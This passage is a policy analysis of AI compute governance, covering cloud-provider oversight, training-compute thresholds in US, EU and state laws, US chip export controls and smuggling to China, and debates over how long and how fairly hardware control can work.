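At a third of peak speed, the run would take about 84 million chip-hours, equivalent to 40,000 chips running for 88 days. Providers already record chip-hours for billing. A customer that has used fewer than 28 million chip-hours cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips with 16-bit arithmetic, so the provider could leave nearly all its customers alone. But each provider's records cover only its own chips, and a developer could split its work among several providers.

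In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and a different group of co-authors proposed giving cloud providers more responsibility. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the providers' four roles as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They would protect AI systems from theft, keep records that policymakers could use, check what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules.

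Compute providers can partly check what their customers are doing without reading their code. Training and inference leave different traces, since a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic while one used for training usually reads data stored nearby. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

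Providers also earn money from the customers they would have to refuse. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators decide who may have large amounts of compute and providers only carry out those decisions.

### Compute thresholds in law

Compute became a legal criterion for AI models in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Developers who were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and share safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

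The order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at this limit would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of full speed. The order therefore covered the machines that could quickly train a reportable model as well as the models themselves. Cloud companies also had to report large training runs by foreign customers.

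President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but thresholds remain in other laws:

| Law | Training compute above which it applies | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force |
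| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. California and New York also set compute thresholds, but require safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers, a financial-technology news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for these developers. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run towards its threshold, so its measure is broader than the one Heim used in 2021.

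The EU threshold is a tenth of the American ones, a gap that training compute would cross in about 21 months at the growth rate Heim found in 2021. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (March 2024), Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four models above the EU threshold and none above 10^26 operations. Sixteen months later, Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American ones.

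In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim describes a threshold as a trigger for further evaluation and scrutiny, not the sole basis for regulating a model. Regulators can use compute figures to decide with little effort which developers to examine, though critics dispute how well these figures identify dangerous models.

These laws use only part of the hardware argument. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between measuring the compute used to train a model and using hardware as a means of control. The EU, California and New York use compute to decide which models or developers have legal duties, but they do not make access to chips depend on fulfilling those duties. Ansari notes that regulators also have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report under the EU Act. Of the four properties, these laws rely mainly on quantifiability. The revoked US order went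 further by requiring reports on clusters and cloud customers, and export controls remain the main example of a government using excludability.

### How much the 2021 series contributed

The series' clearest contribution to this later work was data. The spreadsheet that Heim helped extend in 2021 grew into Epoch AI's dataset, which Sastry and colleagues used to show that training compute had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and to plot well-known models against the thresholds in the US order.

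Heim himself is another link, because he went on to lead GovAI's work on compute governance. His GovAI profile page, *Lennart Heim*, also lists a post at the research organisation RAND. But others were working on the subject before him. Anderljung's 2021 notes cite unpublished work by Shahar Avin and a forthcoming paper by Miles Brundage, and all three researchers later co-authored the 2024 paper.

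The main ideas also had earlier sources. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, who wrote about computing power and the social impact of AI in 2018, as one of the first to highlight compute's role in governance. They cite several of Heim's later works but not the 2021 series. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI had already measured the growth of training compute and stressed how easy compute was to quantify. Saif Khan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had described the chip supply chain and, in Anderljung's summary, argued that the United States should preserve and use its bottleneck.

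Later writers have mostly adopted the 2024 paper's vocabulary. Ansari presents "detectable", "excludable" and "quantifiable" as the standard rationale, citing the paper and its summary. A textbook page, *What makes compute an important resource to govern for AI development?*, has a similar list, "physical, excludable, and quantifiable". Heim's reading list, which he updated until 2024, has the same title as the series, *Transformative AI and Compute*. The reading list may have introduced newcomers to the field, but this influence is hard to measure.

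The evidence that Heim's work influenced law is weaker. The best candidate is the rule on foreign cloud customers in the 2023 US order, though any influence would have come from his later work, not the series. Sastry and colleagues note that Heim and others had already proposed checks on cloud customers because export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. However, Egan and Heim's paper appeared in the same month as the order, and several other researchers had made similar proposals. Anderljung had suggested customer checks in June 2021, before Heim published his series. The timing is consistent with influence, but Sastry and colleagues do not claim that the proposals led to the rule.

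## The case that control over hardware is leaky, temporary or harmful

Critics of compute governance rarely dispute that chips are easier to count than ideas, but they doubt that training compute is a good guide to danger, that governments can keep chips from a determined rival, and that hardware will matter for long. Some also fear the power that control over hardware would create.

### Does training compute track danger?

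A stolen model is cheap to run, as Heim noted in *Transformative AI and Compute*. By 2026 nobody had to steal a capable model, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best take up about 1 terabyte, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. A limit on training therefore does not restrict people who run a finished model.

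The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized thresholds more broadly in 2024. In Ansari's summary, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so a larger training run doesn't reliably produce a more dangerous model. She also objected that thresholds leave out improvements made at inference.

That second point has grown more important. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts, which is called inference scaling. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. Only the first would exceed the EU's threshold. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, but the law does have this gap, because neither the EU Act nor the revoked US order applied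 its compute threshold to inference.

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability if one was distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The distilled model's total excludes the compute used to develop the stronger one. In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim cited Alpaca, a cheap system built by tuning Meta's LLaMA model on an OpenAI model's answers. He thought such a copy could come close to the model it imitated but probably wouldn't surpass it.

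In 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as only a first filter, for which being early and easy to apply matters more than being exact. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, whereas tests of capability need a trained model. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. This answers much of Hooker's first point, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that the filter misses, and inference scaling and distillation both produce such models. Barnett partly answers the inference problem by arguing that if dangerous amounts of inference need a great deal of compute, only large clusters can supply it, and governments may already be watching those.

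Even Ansari, who thinks that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, calls thresholds a useful pre-screen. It is harder to agree on where to set them, and the EU can change its threshold but has no formula for doing so. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari reports a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, since frontier training runs keep growing. This would keep attention on the few largest developers. Barnett argues that governments would have to lower a threshold over time to track a fixed level of danger, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

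Regulators could learn how much a compute threshold misses by giving models just above and just below it the same tests of dangerous capabilities, with the same inference budget. If the models below the threshold often did as well as those above, the threshold would be too high or compute would be the wrong criterion.

### Can governments withhold chips?

US export controls on China are the largest test of whether a government can keep advanced hardware from a rival. The United States imposed them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%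 of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Chinese developers could meanwhile rent American chips in data centres outside China, usually legally. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department's export-control agency was studying these rentals by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. A new rule in November closed this route. It also required licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). At the end of 2026, US policy was therefore looser on direct sales than in early 2025, but stricter on rental.

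Strong evidence supports the objection that controls leak. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this figure on two estimates, one of how many chips left legitimate supply chains (a median of 530,000) and one of how many sellers in China handled (700,000). The two are fairly close, but some of the same cases appear in both. The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI put at between 10% and 80%.

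The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, or roughly 10% of China's training capacity (CNAS (2025)). Epoch AI borrowed part of that method, so the two estimates are not fully independent. In trade records for 2024–25, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds legal rentals and concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered China under the new licences.

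Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The company and its critics may be comparing it with different totals, since 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute but only about 3% of the world's.

In December 2026, House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 12 hours. The Republican chair said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling (Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*, for Axios). Schifrin (2026), in *'Willful blindness'*, for PBS, reported that Huang repeatedly denied knowing about key aspects of the business. On 3 December, senators of both parties asked him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and about his undisclosed relationship with a former executive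 there (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The hearings are good evidence that both parties want stricter enforcement, but senators' opening statements do not show how many chips reached China.

Grunewald writes that in a 2025 audit, Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Those 50,000 chips account for nearly 40% of the computing power in the alleged diversions that Epoch AI listed, although Epoch allows in its model that none of them may have reached China.

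Even leaky controls can leave a rival short of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about 8% if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is included. Chinese factories have not made up the difference. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. However, some of China's shortage is its own government's choice, because it has discouraged purchases of American chips to build up domestic suppliers.

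Huang and others argue that tighter controls only speed up this drive for self-reliance. Rhodium Group's projections make it possible to examine the claim. They give the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms in 2030:

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Permits H200 sales and rental through US cloud companies | 5× | 3× |
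| Enforces strict limits on sales, smuggling and rental | 17× | 5× |

If Huang is right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, the American lead would be 5×, the same as under the permissive policy with slow Chinese growth. On these projections, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls but wouldn't make them counterproductive. To show that they are, Huang's side also needs its other argument, that China's dependence on American chips gives the United States useful leverage.

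The gap between Chinese models and the American ones they trail cannot by itself show whether four years of controls have worked, even if it is small. Nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls, and Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead. Many had access to smuggled or rented chips, so the gap partly reflects weak enforcement. Distillation and published research can also help a developer catch up without matching the leader's compute. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, and benchmarks of its best model don't measure either.

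Data on how much compute particular Chinese models used and where the chips were would be more informative. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among US policymakers in methods that verify a chip's location. If these methods proved reliable, regulators could replace some of the estimates with counts. The November rule also allows a before-and-after comparison, though existing chips will make it less clear for some time.

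### How long could control over hardware last?

Heim did not present compute governance as permanent. In the 2023 interview, he worked out when someone might train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of $100 million. That is a thousandfold fall in cost, or about ten halvings. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every year and that chips would double in price-performance every two years, which together give one and a half halvings a year:

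10 halvings ÷ 1.5 halvings per year ≈ 6.7 years

Heim said seven or eight years but suspected it would take longer, because new ideas might become harder to find, leading developers had stopped publishing their algorithms, and chips' memory was growing more slowly than their speed. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, spoke of "a five- or 10-year era". Heim himself said that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years".

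His assumption about algorithms now looks cautious. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by between 3× and 60× a year. Putting those rates into Heim's calculation, with his assumption about chips unchanged, shortens the period considerably:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time for a $100 million training run to fall to $100,000 | Time for a 10^26-operation run to need only 10^25 |
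|---|---|---|
| 2× (Heim's assumption) | 6.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 60× | 1.6 years | 7 months |

A legislature could plausibly revise a threshold in time if progress ran at 3× a year, but at 60× the threshold would be out of date before most legislatures could amend it.

Heim replied that efficiency also helps whoever is ahead. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a small developer can train a model that used to require ten times its budget, which he called the access effect. A leading developer gets a better model from the same budget, which he called the performance effect. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown later developed this argument in a paper. The argument implies that large developers will usually reach a new capability first, so regulators who watch them get some warning before it spreads.

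That warning is more useful against some dangers than others. Heim hoped that the strongest models, in responsible hands, could defend against weaker ones. This is plausible for software, where a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous however much the leading models improve. Heim conceded that attackers have a large advantage in some kinds of attack.

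Barnett draws the stricter conclusion that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as hardware. Even if they banned training above a threshold, moved all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres and verified one another's compliance, algorithmic progress would let developers train more capable models below the threshold. Governments might therefore need to keep track of leading researchers and interview them about their work. Hardware control would then depend on controlling talent and ideas, which Heim had thought harder to govern than compute. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less.

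Barnett concludes that governments should preserve the option now, while it is fairly cheap. His argument is strongest for people who think they may one day need to stop frontier training with high confidence. He accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

Chip factories may spread too. Ansari warns that chip-making will stay concentrated enough for hardware governance for only a limited and shrinking time, while Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Algorithmic progress seems likely to weaken hardware controls sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, that requirement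 would fall about 420-fold over those five and a half years. A training run that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 2.4 × 10^23, less than GPT-3 used in 2020, and about 100 H100s could complete it in 12 weeks at a third of their peak speed. The new chips might still help regulators watch the largest developers, but they would arrive too late to keep today's frontier capabilities scarce.

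### Who gains power?

Heim's 2021 forecast that academic AI groups would need budgets like those of high-energy physics now looks too low, at least for groups that want to train frontier models. If a $1 billion training run needs chips worth 20 times its cost, as GPT-4's did, those chips would cost $20 billion, several times the construction cost of the Large Hadron Collider. A few companies can pay that. Regulation could entrench them further if it made licences expensive or let officials decide who may buy chips.

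Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this danger in their 2024 paper, along with threats to privacy and commercial secrets. They proposed that governments exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, and develop privacy-preserving ways to check compliance. They also recommended that governments reserve hardware controls for risks that justify acting before harm occurs, periodically review which technologies they control, and give affected parties procedural safeguards. In 2023, Heim had also warned that some mechanisms could enable a surveillance state, and stressed that he meant specialised AI chips, not all computers.

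The exemption for small users may be hard to keep. As training becomes more efficient, a government that wants to prevent a given danger has to monitor ever smaller clusters, which Barnett agrees would be more intrusive. Inference raises a sharper privacy problem, because monitoring how people use a model may mean examining their individual requests, whereas a cloud provider can report a large training run from its billing records. So the guardrails are most credible while dangerous capabilities still require enormous training runs.

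Governments may also use control over hardware to gain power over other countries. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described the aim of winning the AI race as preserving American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". The same policy can serve both safety and national advantage. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic argues that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if controls slow China's too. Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia profits from selling them chips.

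Publicly funded compute is the main proposal for spreading access. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points to the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which pool computing capacity for broad use. The BigScience collaboration has trained openly licensed language models with publicly granted supercomputer time. Programmes of this size cannot match the leading companies, but researchers don't need to train a frontier model to study an open-weight one or to check a developer's safety claims.

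A state that owns the chips also decides who may use them, so public ownership does not by itself disperse power. Garrido-Merchán proposes treating compute as a commons, in which most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. That would be harder for compute than for data, because computing time used by one person is unavailable to others. Someone has to ration it, and who does so would determine whether a public programme weakened the existing gatekeepers or added another.
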